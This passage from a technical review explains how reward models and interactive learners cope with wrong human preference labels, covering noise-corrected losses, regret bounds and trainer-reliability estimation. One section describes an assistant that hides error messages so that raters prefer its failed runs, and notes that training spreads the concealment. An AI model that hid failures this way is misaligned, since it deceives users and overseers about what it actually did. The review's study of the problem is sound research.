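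The algorithm can also discard a correct rating that conflicts with the others. Suppose no camera has failed, and the owner rates the third room at −6 because a baby is asleep there. The robot observes 1, 2, −6, 4 and 5. The −6 conflicts with the ratings of all four other rooms, just as the shower's 9 did, so the algorithm marks it as corrupt and replaces it with 3. The robot then treats the room as ordinary. A designer could prevent this by placing the baby's room far from the others in the distance measure, but would need to know in advance where the owner would object.

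## How do reward models learn from wrongly labelled comparisons?

Developers of chat assistants collect many thousands of raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. They then train a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, to predict these choices, which serve as labels. Some of the labels are wrong, and the developers usually don't know which.

### The Bradley-Terry model

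Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the version now used for language models. The probability that a rater prefers answer w to answer l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(w beats l) = σ( r(w) − r(l) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

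This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. If w is the answer that the rater chose, the loss for that label is:

L(w, l) = −log σ( r(w) − r(l) )

Training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible.

Each label changes the two answers' scores in proportion to the gradient of the loss, whose size is one minus the probability the model currently gives that label. If the model gives the better answer a 0.9 probability of being preferred, a correct label widens the gap between the scores with a gradient of size 0.1, while a flipped label narrows it with a gradient of size 0.9. At that point, one flipped label cancels nine correct ones. A flipped label also affects the scores of other answers, because the network gives similar scores to similar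 answers. If a rater mistakenly prefers an answer with an invented citation, the scores of other answers with invented citations rise too.

Random flips also shrink the gaps between rewards. Suppose careful raters would always choose the better answer, but slips flip a fifth of the labels. The reward model then learns to give the better answer a 0.8 probability of being chosen, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, and more labels won't widen it. The model still ranks the answers correctly, but the gap is the same whether the worse answer is clumsy or dangerous, as long as careful raters would reject it every time. A language model trained on these rewards could accept a serious fault in return for a few small improvements in style.

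### Error rates, measured and injected

It is hard to measure how many labels in an ordinary dataset are wrong, because researchers usually collect the labels to find out what people prefer and have no correct answers to check them against. Some published error rates are measurements, but many are values that researchers chose for an experiment.

How often raters disagree is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of how often they make mistakes. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites earlier studies that observed about 25 per cent disagreement among labellers, and gives 5 to 38 per cent as a realistic range for errors. But the disagreement rate isn't the error rate. Two raters who each make independent mistakes 15 per cent of the time disagree on about a quarter of pairs. Disagreement also misses the mistakes that raters share, and it includes differences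 in taste where neither rater is wrong. The 2026 figures of 60 and 55 per cent for the simulated robot hand, mentioned earlier, measure disagreement with a programmed reward.

Rajaram and colleagues deliberately reversed 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in existing datasets. With up to 20 per cent reversed, the returns of some standard methods fell by as much as 73 per cent on particular datasets. Their own method's returns held steady up to 20 per cent, but every method got worse at 40. Their method learns a single summary of all the preferred trajectories, rather than fitting individual comparisons, and rewards new behaviour for resembling that summary, so a few wrong labels make little difference.

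Other error rates are assumptions. Some datasets record how strongly a rater preferred an answer, and some developers convert these grades into probabilities that they choose by hand. In an example from Afsharrad and colleagues, "significantly better" means a probability of 0.95 that the preference is right, and "negligibly better" means 0.65, so the error rates are 5 and 35 per cent. Afsharrad and colleagues object to setting these values by hand and instead learn from the data how large a difference in reward each grade represents.

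Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, simulated labelling errors. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so mistakes fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality. With and without noise, the gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that training let the language model move far enough from its starting point. Noise of this kind does make learning less efficient. The similar growth with and without noise depends heavily on the mistakes being independent and mostly limited to pairs of similar quality.

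### Correcting for a known noise rate

A developer who knows how often labels are flipped can change the loss to cancel the effect of the flips on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adapts this technique from research on classification with noisy labels to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The same correction works for reward models.

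Let ε be the noise rate, the probability that a label is the reverse of the correct one. The aim is a new loss L̂ whose average over flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. If w is really the better answer, this requires:

(1 − ε)·L̂(w, l) + ε·L̂(l, w) = L(w, l)

The same has to hold if l is the better answer:

(1 − ε)·L̂(l, w) + ε·L̂(w, l) = L(l, w)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The terms with L̂(l, w) cancel, and since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, what remains is:

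L̂(w, l) = [ (1 − ε)·L(w, l) − ε·L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

For example, let ε be 0.2 and suppose the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.9. The ordinary loss is −log 0.9 = 0.105 for a correct label and −log 0.1 = 2.303 for a flipped one. The corrected losses are:

- correct label: (0.8 × 0.105 − 0.2 × 2.303) / 0.6 ≈ −0.63
- flipped label: (0.8 × 2.303 − 0.2 × 0.105) / 0.6 ≈ 3.03

Four labels in five are correct, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.03 ≈ 0.105, the loss the model would have on clean labels. The ordinary loss would average 0.545.

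The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the pull of every label, or 1/3 in this example, without identifying which labels are flipped. A correct label now pulls with 0.43 and a flipped one with 1.23. On average, the net pull is 0.8 × 0.43 − 0.2 × 1.23 = 0.1 towards the better answer, exactly as with clean labels. The pull also varies more from one label to the next, so the developer needs more data. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the number of comparisons has to grow by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

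An older remedy, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one: (1 − ε)·L(w, l) + ε·L(l, w). This "conservative" loss stops the model from becoming too sure of any label, but it doesn't remove the bias. In the example where careful raters always agree and slips flip a fifth of the labels, the ordinary loss trains the model to give the better answer a probability of 0.8. The conservative loss lowers that to 0.68 because it adds more noise to labels that are already noisy.

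Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses by training a small language model to complete film reviews in a positive tone. An automatic sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs in which one review was clearly more positive, then reversed 40 per cent of the labels at random. The table gives the average true reward for direct training and for training with a reward model.

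| Loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, noisy labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative, noisy labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrected, noisy labels | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best in both columns, but the test suited it because the researchers had injected the errors themselves and knew the rate was 40 per cent everywhere. For real data, they suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on comparisons held back from training. However, the same raters labelled those comparisons and made the same kinds of error.

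### Limiting or removing doubtful labels

A developer who doesn't know the noise rate can instead reduce the influence of labels that fit badly. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own correction term δ:

P(w beats l) = σ( r(w) − r(l) + δ )

A positive δ means that something other than the rewards pushed the rater towards w. If δ were free, the method could explain every label this way and learn nothing about the rewards. It therefore adds a penalty of λ × |δ| to the loss, which keeps most of the terms at zero. The best value of δ has a simple formula:

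δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − ( r(w) − r(l) ), 0 )

If the model already gives the label a probability of at least 1 − λ, δ is zero. Otherwise δ raises the probability to exactly 1 − λ. A label's pull is one minus the resulting probability, so it is never more than λ. With λ = 0.3, a flipped label that the model gives a probability of 0.1 has a pull of 0.3 instead of 0.9, while a correct label with a probability of 0.9 still has a pull of 0.1. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the correct ones now have the larger total pull, at 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 compared with 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

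Bukharin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the learned rewards. If s of n comparisons are corrupt, the squared error is at most a constant times s/n, plus the error expected from clean data. The bound shrinks to zero only if the share of corrupt labels does. It doesn't show that the cap helps, so evidence for that has to come from experiments. The theorem sets the penalty at a level equivalent to λ = 1, and no label's pull exceeds 1, so every δ stays at zero and the method is the same as an ordinary fit with bounded rewards.

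In one set of experiments, simulated robots learned to run from comparisons between short stretches of movement. The researchers reversed the labels on the clearest pairs, where the true rewards differed most. The table shows the returns as a fraction of what an agent earned when it learned from the true reward. (The paper gives the first of the three shares, and the other two follow from its formula.)

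| Share of labels reversed | HalfCheetah, ordinary loss | HalfCheetah, with δ | Ant, ordinary loss | Ant, with δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The correction usually helped a little, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Both methods failed when a quarter of the labels were reversed. The wrong labels were all on the clearest pairs, so they misled the robots about the differences that mattered most. Random flips at the same rate would still have left the right answer with a clear majority on every kind of pair.

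The same paper applied the method to two well-known sets of human comparisons without adding errors. The method gave a positive δ to 1.2 per cent of the labels on dialogues and 10.8 per cent of those on summaries. These shares are the method's own estimates and depend on λ. The language model Claude 3 agreed with the human label less often on the comparisons with a positive δ, which gives the estimates some outside support. The method also raised the share of test prompts on which Claude 3 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, from 60 to 64 per cent for dialogue and from 58 to 62 per cent for summaries.

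Other methods discard the labels that fit worst. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that a fraction ε of the labels is corrupt. Its method searches for the rewards and the fraction 1 − ε of the labels that fit each other best, and ignores the other labels. RIME (Cheng et al., 2024) filters labels during training. As Rajaram and colleagues describe it, RIME measures how far each label is from the model's prediction and drops those beyond a threshold that changes over time. For a label that only names a winner, this measure equals the Bradley-Terry loss. A designer can also reverse a label that fits badly instead of dropping it, which corrects a wrong label but makes a correct one wrong.

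*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later. Filtering by loss works because the labels with a high loss early in training are therefore mostly exceptions. These include random flips, but also correct labels about unusual cases. Bukharin and colleagues say that their method can treat data from regions where the true reward changes abruptly as outliers, which can improve the learned rewards elsewhere but not in those regions. Their comparison included a simple filter that trained a model, dropped the labels it fitted poorly and trained again. It matched the δ method on summaries, with 63 per cent, but reached only 55 per cent on dialogues, worse than ordinary training on all the labels.

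A different loss can limit the effect of flips without a noise rate or a threshold. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant. The simplest example is the probability that the model gives to the answer the rater rejected. If the loss is ℓ for a correct label, it is 1 − ℓ for a flipped one, so with a noise rate of ε the average is:

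(1 − ε)·ℓ + ε·(1 − ℓ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·ℓ

For any ε below one half, the reward model with the lowest average loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean labels. In the running example, a correct label and a flipped label produce gradients of size 0.09 in opposite directions, so the more common label determines the direction of the average update. The Bradley-Terry loss lacks this property because it grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to a label approaches zero.

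Nishimori and colleagues prove that this approach ranks the answers correctly under their assumptions. They also prove that a correct ranking is enough for training to improve on the starting model, though not how large the improvement will be. Their result allows the error rate to depend on whether the first or the second answer in a pair is better. That would cover a rater who leans towards whichever answer appears first, if the answers appear in random order. They also mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, regardless of quality. This annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5 did better, which violates their condition that both error rates be below one half. No choice of loss can recover the correct ranking from labels that are always wrong.

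### Errors concentrated in a few comparisons

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a low average error rate hides a region where most labels are wrong. Suppose the robot owner with the faulty kitchen camera makes 1,000 comparisons, 60 of them about the kitchen. She gets 48 of those 60 wrong, but only 2 of the other 940. Her overall error rate is 5 per cent, but in the kitchen it is 80 per cent.

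Assume that careful raters would always choose the better option. An ordinary reward model that can treat the kitchen separately learns to give the better option a probability of 0.2 there. The corrected loss with ε = 0.05 makes this slightly worse. If the true local rate is e, the average corrected loss is:

[ (1 − ε − e)·L(w, l) + (e − ε)·L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

With e = 0.8, the weights on the right and wrong orders are 0.17 and 0.83, so the model gives the better option a probability of only 0.17. The formula amplifies the majority label, which is wrong in the kitchen. Symmetric losses also follow the majority. Trimming the worst-fitting 5 per cent would remove 50 labels, and once the model has learned the pattern in the kitchen, these would probably include the 12 correct kitchen labels.

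Setting ε to 0.8 for the kitchen alone would give the right order, but the developer can't work out the local error rate from the labels. Suppose raters choose option A over option B in 74 per cent of comparisons. It could be that A is better, careful raters would choose it 90 per cent of the time, and errors flip 20 per cent of the labels. Or it could be that B is better, careful raters would choose A 10 per cent of the time, and errors flip 80 per cent of the labels. Both explanations predict the same 74 per cent. As with the mirror-image environments in the previous section, the developer has to make an assumption that they can't check against the labels.

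Xu and colleagues make such an assumption. They reject a single noise rate as unrealistic and estimate a separate probability of a flip, ε_x, for each comparison x. A small logistic regression predicts it from the lengths of the two answers, from how predictable their wording is to the language model, and from the rewards that the model currently gives them. The reasoning is that long or convoluted answers are harder to judge. If p is the probability that the model gives to a label before any flip, the loss is:

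−log[ (1 − ε_x)·p + ε_x·(1 − p) ]

When ε_x = 0.2, a flipped label with p = 0.1 pulls with 0.21 instead of 0.9, and a correct label with p = 0.9 pulls with 0.07 instead of 0.1. At ε_x = 0.5, the label has no effect. Above 0.5, the pull reverses, so the label counts as evidence for the other answer. The first stage of training uses the partly trained language model to help fit the flip predictor. Training then alternates between the two.

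The paper claims that this works as well as clean data in the long run, provided that the estimated flip probabilities are accurate. But the predictor learns from the same labels as the language model and relies partly on that model's scores, so both can learn the same mistake. The predictor's features also limit it. They all stay the same if the two answers swap places, so ε_x can't depend on which answer the rater chose. If raters tend to pick the longer answer even when it is worse, labels that favour the shorter answer are more trustworthy. The predictor can learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ greatly, but it then has to discount both kinds of label equally.

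### How regret grows with corruption

In some recent theory, the only assumption about the errors is a limit on their total amount. This gives bounds on the agent's regret over K episodes. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average regret per episode shrinks to zero.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* limits an adversary to C flips, as mentioned earlier. The adversary sees each correct label before deciding whether to reverse it, and the learner knows C but not which labels are wrong. The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The agent also cares especially about bad outcomes, so it maximises the average return over the worst fraction α of trajectories. When the agent knows how its actions affect the environment, its regret is at most roughly:

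(d/κ)·√(K/α) + d·C/(κ·α)

The number κ reflects how sharply the raters' choices respond to differences in reward. The first term bounds the loss from learning with clean labels, and the second bounds the loss added by corruption. If d/κ is 1 and we ignore the constants, the first term is 100 over 10,000 episodes with α = 1 (ordinary average return). A hundred flips add another 100. If the adversary flips 5 per cent of the labels, C is 500, and the second term is five times the first. If the share stays at 5 per cent as K grows, the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss per episode will shrink.

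Wrong labels do more harm when the learner is more cautious. With α = 0.1, the first term rises to 316, but the second rises to 5,000. An error about one of the worst trajectories can count up to 1/α times as much as in an ordinary average. Wrong labels about rare disasters can therefore do the most harm to learners that most need to avoid those disasters.

To limit the effect of wrong labels, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it has little other evidence, since a single flipped label has the most influence there. It sets the weight before reading the label, so it doesn't penalise a label for contradicting what it has learned. But it also discounts correct labels about unfamiliar situations.

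Asking more people helps only up to a point. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources, such as annotators, experts or other reward models, each of which labels every comparison. In each episode, they take the difference between a source's probability of preferring the agent's trajectory and the probability for an ideal judge. For every source, these differences may add up to at most ω over all K episodes. Given the trajectories, the sources' random errors are independent. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret of their algorithm is at most:

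√(K/M) + ω

They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With 10,000 episodes, going from 4 sources to 100 cuts the first term from 50 to 10 but leaves ω unchanged, because all the sources may deviate in the same direction. Once ω exceeds about √(K/M), more raters hardly help. A learner that treats the labels as unbiased and simply pools them can do far worse. In a case constructed by Shi and colleagues, its regret is around ω·√K, which for ω = 40 is 4,000 instead of about 50.

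The faulty kitchen camera shows how demanding the limit on ω is. If an ideal judge would prefer a given trajectory with probability 0.9 and people watching through the camera prefer it with probability 0.2, each such comparison adds 0.7 to the total that ω must cover. If 6 per cent of episodes involve the kitchen, ω has to be at least 420 for 10,000 episodes and 4,200 for 100,000. A persistent error therefore adds a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

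### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that can hide error messages, which leads to persistent labelling errors of this kind even though the rater makes no slip. If the assistant fails to install a driver in two runs and hides the error message only in the second, the second run is no better than the first, and arguably worse, since the user won't know that anything needs fixing.

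Suppose the user values a successful installation at 1 and a failed one at −1. The visible error shows that the first run failed, so she values it at −1. A clean screen usually means success, so she might give the second run a 90 per cent chance of success and value it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The difference is 1.8, so under the Bradley-Terry model she prefers the run with the hidden error 86 per cent of the time.

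Making her more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. If she thinks a clean screen means success only half the time, she values that run at 0 and still prefers it to a visible failure 73 per cent of the time. As long as she thinks success is possible, she can reasonably prefer the clean screen based on what she sees.

None of the methods above would correct these labels. Most of the labels favour the hidden error, so the corrected loss and the symmetric losses favour it too, for any assumed noise rate below one half. An outlier method would be more likely to flag the 14 per cent of labels that favour the honest run. The flip predictor of Xu and colleagues uses the length and wording of answers, neither of which shows whether the user could see the error. The problem also grows during training, because an assistant that learns to hide errors produces more comparisons with hidden errors.

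Information from outside the labels would help. For instance, the developer could give some raters the full installation log and compare their choices with those of raters who saw only the screen. The difference would show how often the ordinary labels are wrong when an error is hidden, which is the local noise rate. This works much like the safe states in the previous section. It depends on the developer knowing that a log exists and that the assistant can't tamper with it.

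## How does an agent estimate the reliability of a human trainer?

The methods in the previous section mostly learn from large datasets of comparisons. A robot that learns while its owner watches has far fewer labels, but the person who gave each one is usually known, so the robot can estimate how often that person is right. To do that, it needs a way to check which labels were right.

### Policy shaping

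Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, consider a trainer who sometimes labels an agent's action "right" or "wrong". Many earlier methods converted such labels into rewards, and designers had to tune the size of those rewards by hand. Griffith and colleagues instead treat each label as evidence about whether the action was the best one in that state. Their algorithm has one parameter for the trainer, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct (1 − ε in the notation of the previous section).

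Suppose the agent starts with even odds that an action is good. Each "right" multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts matters. If d is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones:

P(action is good) = C^d / ( C^d + (1 − C)^d )

With d = 3, the two values of C below give very different results:

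- C = 0.8: 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 0.985
- C = 0.55: 0.166 / (0.166 + 0.091) ≈ 0.65

At C = 0.55, the agent would need d = 21 to become as confident as it is at C = 0.8 with d = 3. At C = 0.5 the labels have no effect, and below 0.5 the agent treats each label as if it meant the opposite.

The agent also learns from the task's reward. For each action, it multiplies the probability that the action is best according to the labels by the probability according to its own experience, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a robot estimates from experience that a low path has a 10 per cent chance of being better than a high one, but its owner has said "right" to the low path three more times than "wrong". The low path's probability rises to 88 per cent with C = 0.8, but only to 17 per cent with C = 0.55.

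Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated trainer in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When labels were right only 55 per cent of the time and the agent's estimate of this rate was correct, the agent learned about as fast as one without a trainer. In Pac-Man, three other methods that converted the labels into rewards did worse than an agent without a trainer.

Griffith and colleagues also gave the agent wrong values of C. When the true value was 0.8, an agent that assumed 0.55 got almost no benefit from the labels, while one that assumed 1.0 learned faster than one that assumed the correct value. They therefore recommend a slight overestimate, although they warn that overestimating C can produce a worse policy when labels are rare. The work on β described earlier recommended erring low. The difference may be that Griffith's agents also received the game's true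 score, which limits the damage a wrong label can do.

In a large state space, an agent rarely gets two labels for the same state. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a neural network to extend the labels to similar states. The network's loss has the same form as the flip-probability loss of Xu and colleagues, but uses one noise rate that the designer sets in advance. On a simulated robot arm with 75 per cent of labels correct, the tuned agent earned 14 per cent more reward during training than a tuned agent that ignores the error rate. With 60 per cent correct, it did not significantly outperform an agent that received no labels.

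### Estimating C from the agent's own experience

Designers rarely know C. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate it separately for each of several trainers while the agent learns. They use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two calculations. One works out how likely each action is to be the best, given the agent's experience and the current C. The other works out C, given those probabilities. If p is the probability that an action is best, and a trainer has called it "right" h⁺ times and "wrong" h⁻ times, the new estimate is:

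C = ( p·h⁺ + (1 − p)·h⁻ ) / ( h⁺ + h⁻ )

For example, suppose a robot has learned from rewards that the high path is 90 per cent likely to be better than the low one. Its owner has called the high path "wrong" four times and "right" once. The algorithm starts at C = 0.5, where labels have no effect, so p is 0.9 and the new C is (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) / 5 = 0.26. At that value, the "wrong" labels count as evidence for the high path, which raises p above 0.99, and C settles at about 0.2. If the robot had instead learned from rewards that the high path was 10 per cent likely to be better, the same five labels would have led to a C of about 0.8.

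The algorithm therefore judges the trainer's labels against the policy that the agent has learned from the task's reward. That policy is poor early in training, so the algorithm averages its estimates of the trainer's reliability over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes. It gives more weight to states where the trainer has given many labels and where the agent's estimates of future reward are large. Those reward estimates start near zero, so a large one suggests that the agent has some experience in that state.

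Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer labelled about a fifth of the actions. All eight estimates converged to the true values, and the agent earned more reward than either an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer or one that learned without trainers. In separate tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with C = 0.2, who was usually wrong, helped about as much as one with C = 0.8, because the agent learned to reverse the labels.

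### Reliability that depends on the state

Each of these simulated trainers was equally reliable in every state. Yamagata and colleagues estimate one C per trainer. They leave separate estimates for groups of states to future work, which they say could detect a trainer who is unreliable only in certain situations.

A single value can do a lot of harm in those situations. The owner with the frozen camera gives labels that are 95 per cent right overall but 20 per cent right in the kitchen. If the robot uses C = 0.95 everywhere and she mistakenly approves a kitchen action three times, the formula gives a probability above 99.9 per cent that the action is good.

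Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, estimate reliability separately for each action in each state. Their algorithm, REPaIR, relies on a reward function that an expert has written and that they assume is correct. It compares each label with the total reward of the episodes in which the label occurred. Let R_best be the highest total among those episodes, and let R_min and R_max be the lowest and highest values of R_best for any label so far. Then:

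trust in a "right" label = (R_best − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Trust in a "wrong" label is one minus this fraction. REPaIR keeps a label if trust is above an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is below a lower threshold, and otherwise discards it. The researchers set the thresholds at 0.35 and 0.05 when they combined REPaIR with policy shaping. With these thresholds, if the values of R_best run from 0 to 100 and an action's best episode earned 90, REPaIR keeps a "right" label (trust 0.9) and discards a "wrong" one (trust 0.1).

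The researchers tested this on a simulated task of sorting objects into two bins. They chose a random share of states to receive correct labels. They then compared policy shaping plus REPaIR, with C fixed at 0.8, against plain policy shaping at ten values of C. The table shows how many of these ten comparisons had a statistically significant difference.

| States with correct labels | REPaIR better | No significant difference | REPaIR worse |
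|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

REPaIR helped most when labels were correct in some states and incorrect in others, a case that no single value of C fits. When all labels were correct, adding REPaIR to two other learning methods did worse than five of the ten trust settings for one method and six for the other, presumably because it discarded some good labels.

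The same researchers tested REPaIR on a real robot arm learning to grasp a cup, with a camera system in place of a human trainer. The arm fully blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of positions, so the errors in its feedback depended on the state. The arm's average score was 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with plain policy shaping at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. With only five runs of each version, the differences were not statistically significant.

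Judging a label by the best episode can make REPaIR reverse a warning about a rare accident. Suppose the owner says "wrong" whenever the robot carries coffee over her laptop, but nothing has spilled yet, and one of those trips earned the highest total so far. Trust in her label is then zero, so REPaIR changes it to "right". A later spill wouldn't restore that trust, because the algorithm stores only the best total.

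REPaIR also learns nothing about states the robot hasn't visited. To generalise, an agent needs a model of what each person knows. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* developed one for classification, in which each annotator's accuracy varies with the item. Daniels-Koch and Freedman, in *The Expertise Problem*, argue that learning from human feedback needs this kind of model too, since the reliability of feedback depends on both the teacher and the part of the task. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found that specialised artificial trainers, although better at the task themselves, also knew little about states outside their usual route.

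Czempin and others have since built a reward-learning method in which each annotator has a rationality parameter β that depends on the context. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as learning the reward and the annotators' expertise together from stored comparisons. It assumes that no annotator is systematically wrong, so β can't be negative. The method could therefore learn to ignore the owner's labels in the kitchen but not to reverse them. It uses a trusted set of comparisons to choose between versions of the model.

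Estimating reliability by region also takes more data. If the robot could check 1,000 of the owner's labels, its estimate of her overall C would have a standard error of less than one percentage point. With only ten labels from the kitchen, the standard error there would be about 13 points.

### Labels that change as the agent improves

All these estimates assume that a reliable trainer gives the same action the same label every time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people don't label actions this consistently. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing green squares. Bad dogs walked through the green squares, good dogs took the shortest permitted route, and "alright" dogs avoided the green squares but took a detour.

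Each worker saw the dog make three trips and rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance to be bad, alright or good on the first two trips, depending on the group, and alright on the third. Workers gave the first step of the third trip an average rating of +9.8 if they had seen a bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen an alright one and −10.8 if they had seen a good one. On average, they rewarded the same step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour.

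An agent that expects fixed labels would treat this change as inconsistency. Suppose an owner says "right" to a detour ten times while her robot is still learning to avoid the flower bed, then "wrong" ten times once she wants it to take the shortest path. In policy shaping, d is zero because the labels cancel out. In the method of Yamagata and colleagues, the estimate of C is (10p + 10(1 − p)) / 20 = 0.5, whatever probability p the robot assigns to the detour being right. Both methods therefore treat her labels as random, even though she answered sensibly all twenty times.

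MacGlashan and colleagues favour the "better than usual" reading of feedback described earlier, and they measure it by an action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a, and V(s) is the state's value under the agent's current policy. If crossing the flower bed has a value of 1, the detour 2 and the shortest path 3, the detour's advantage is +1 for a robot that always crosses the flower bed and −1 for one that always takes the shortest path. The experiment only partly fits this account. For a dog that already took the detour, the advantage would be about zero, but workers gave that dog the lowest average rating. They were probably also judging it against the behaviour they wanted.

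The COACH algorithm adjusts the policy directly in proportion to each piece of feedback. One of its developers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each. An older method, TAMER, treats feedback as a measurement of a fixed quantity. In one test, the trainer taught a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession. A single, weaker reward for staying then made the robot move, because it lowered the estimated value of staying. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. However, COACH does not estimate the trainer's reliability, so it learns from mistaken feedback as readily as from correct feedback.

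Timing can also make a good trainer look unreliable. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa and colleagues (2018) simulated a person whose feedback arrived immediately 30 per cent of the time and one or two steps late otherwise. An agent that ignores the delay attaches 70 per cent of the feedback to the wrong step. They found that feedback could then do more harm than good. Their own agent spreads each piece of feedback over several recent actions. It also gives human feedback less weight as training goes on, but it follows a fixed schedule rather than an estimate of reliability.

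### When the agent has no independent reward

Yamagata's method and REPaIR both estimate a trainer's reliability by checking her feedback against a reward function that someone has already written. If that function is correct and complete, the agent could eventually learn the task without a trainer, and feedback only saves time. But a trainer may be correcting the agent because the reward function leaves something out. Her feedback then conflicts with the reward function, and the agent lowers its estimate of her reliability.

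If people's feedback is the only source of information about the reward, the agent can only check whether it agrees with other feedback or with what the agent has learned so far. Hosseini and colleagues study this case. Their method learns a shared reward model r and a trust value α for each expert, who may be a person or a program:

P(expert prefers A to B) = σ( α·( r(A) − r(B) ) )

A positive α means that the expert usually agrees with the learned reward, and zero means that the expert's choices look random. If α is negative, the method reverses those choices. But changing the sign of every reward and every α doesn't change any of the probabilities, much as in the mirror-image environments of Everitt and colleagues. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the experts with positive α are the reliable ones.

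The method resolves this by starting with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every expert, so its first update follows the majority. Hosseini and colleagues compared this starting point with large random rewards, using simulated experts and 200 runs for each mixture. The table shows how often the method learned a reward that pointed in the right direction.

| Experts | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
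|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the rewards started at zero, the method always followed the majority of experts, even when the majority was wrong. When the rewards started at large random values, the method tended to treat experts as reliable if their labels happened to agree with those values, so it often reversed the labels of three reliable experts.

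When an expert gave reversed answers only some of the time, the method gave that expert's answers less weight but did not flip them. It would presumably also give slightly less weight, in every room, to the labels from the owner with the frozen kitchen camera.

Recent methods for language models also rely on the majority. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses EM to score each annotator by how often they match the estimated true preferences, but those estimates come from the annotators' own labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability weight, which is possible only because it assumes that most comparisons are reliable. If three relatives judge the kitchen through the frozen camera while the owner stands in the room, the relatives will agree, and such a method will tend to rate the owner's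 feedback as less reliable.

*Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) describes a system that reviews old feedback as its trust in trainers changes, and that also asks additional, different trainers. Asking new trainers would help in the kitchen if some of them could see the room directly.

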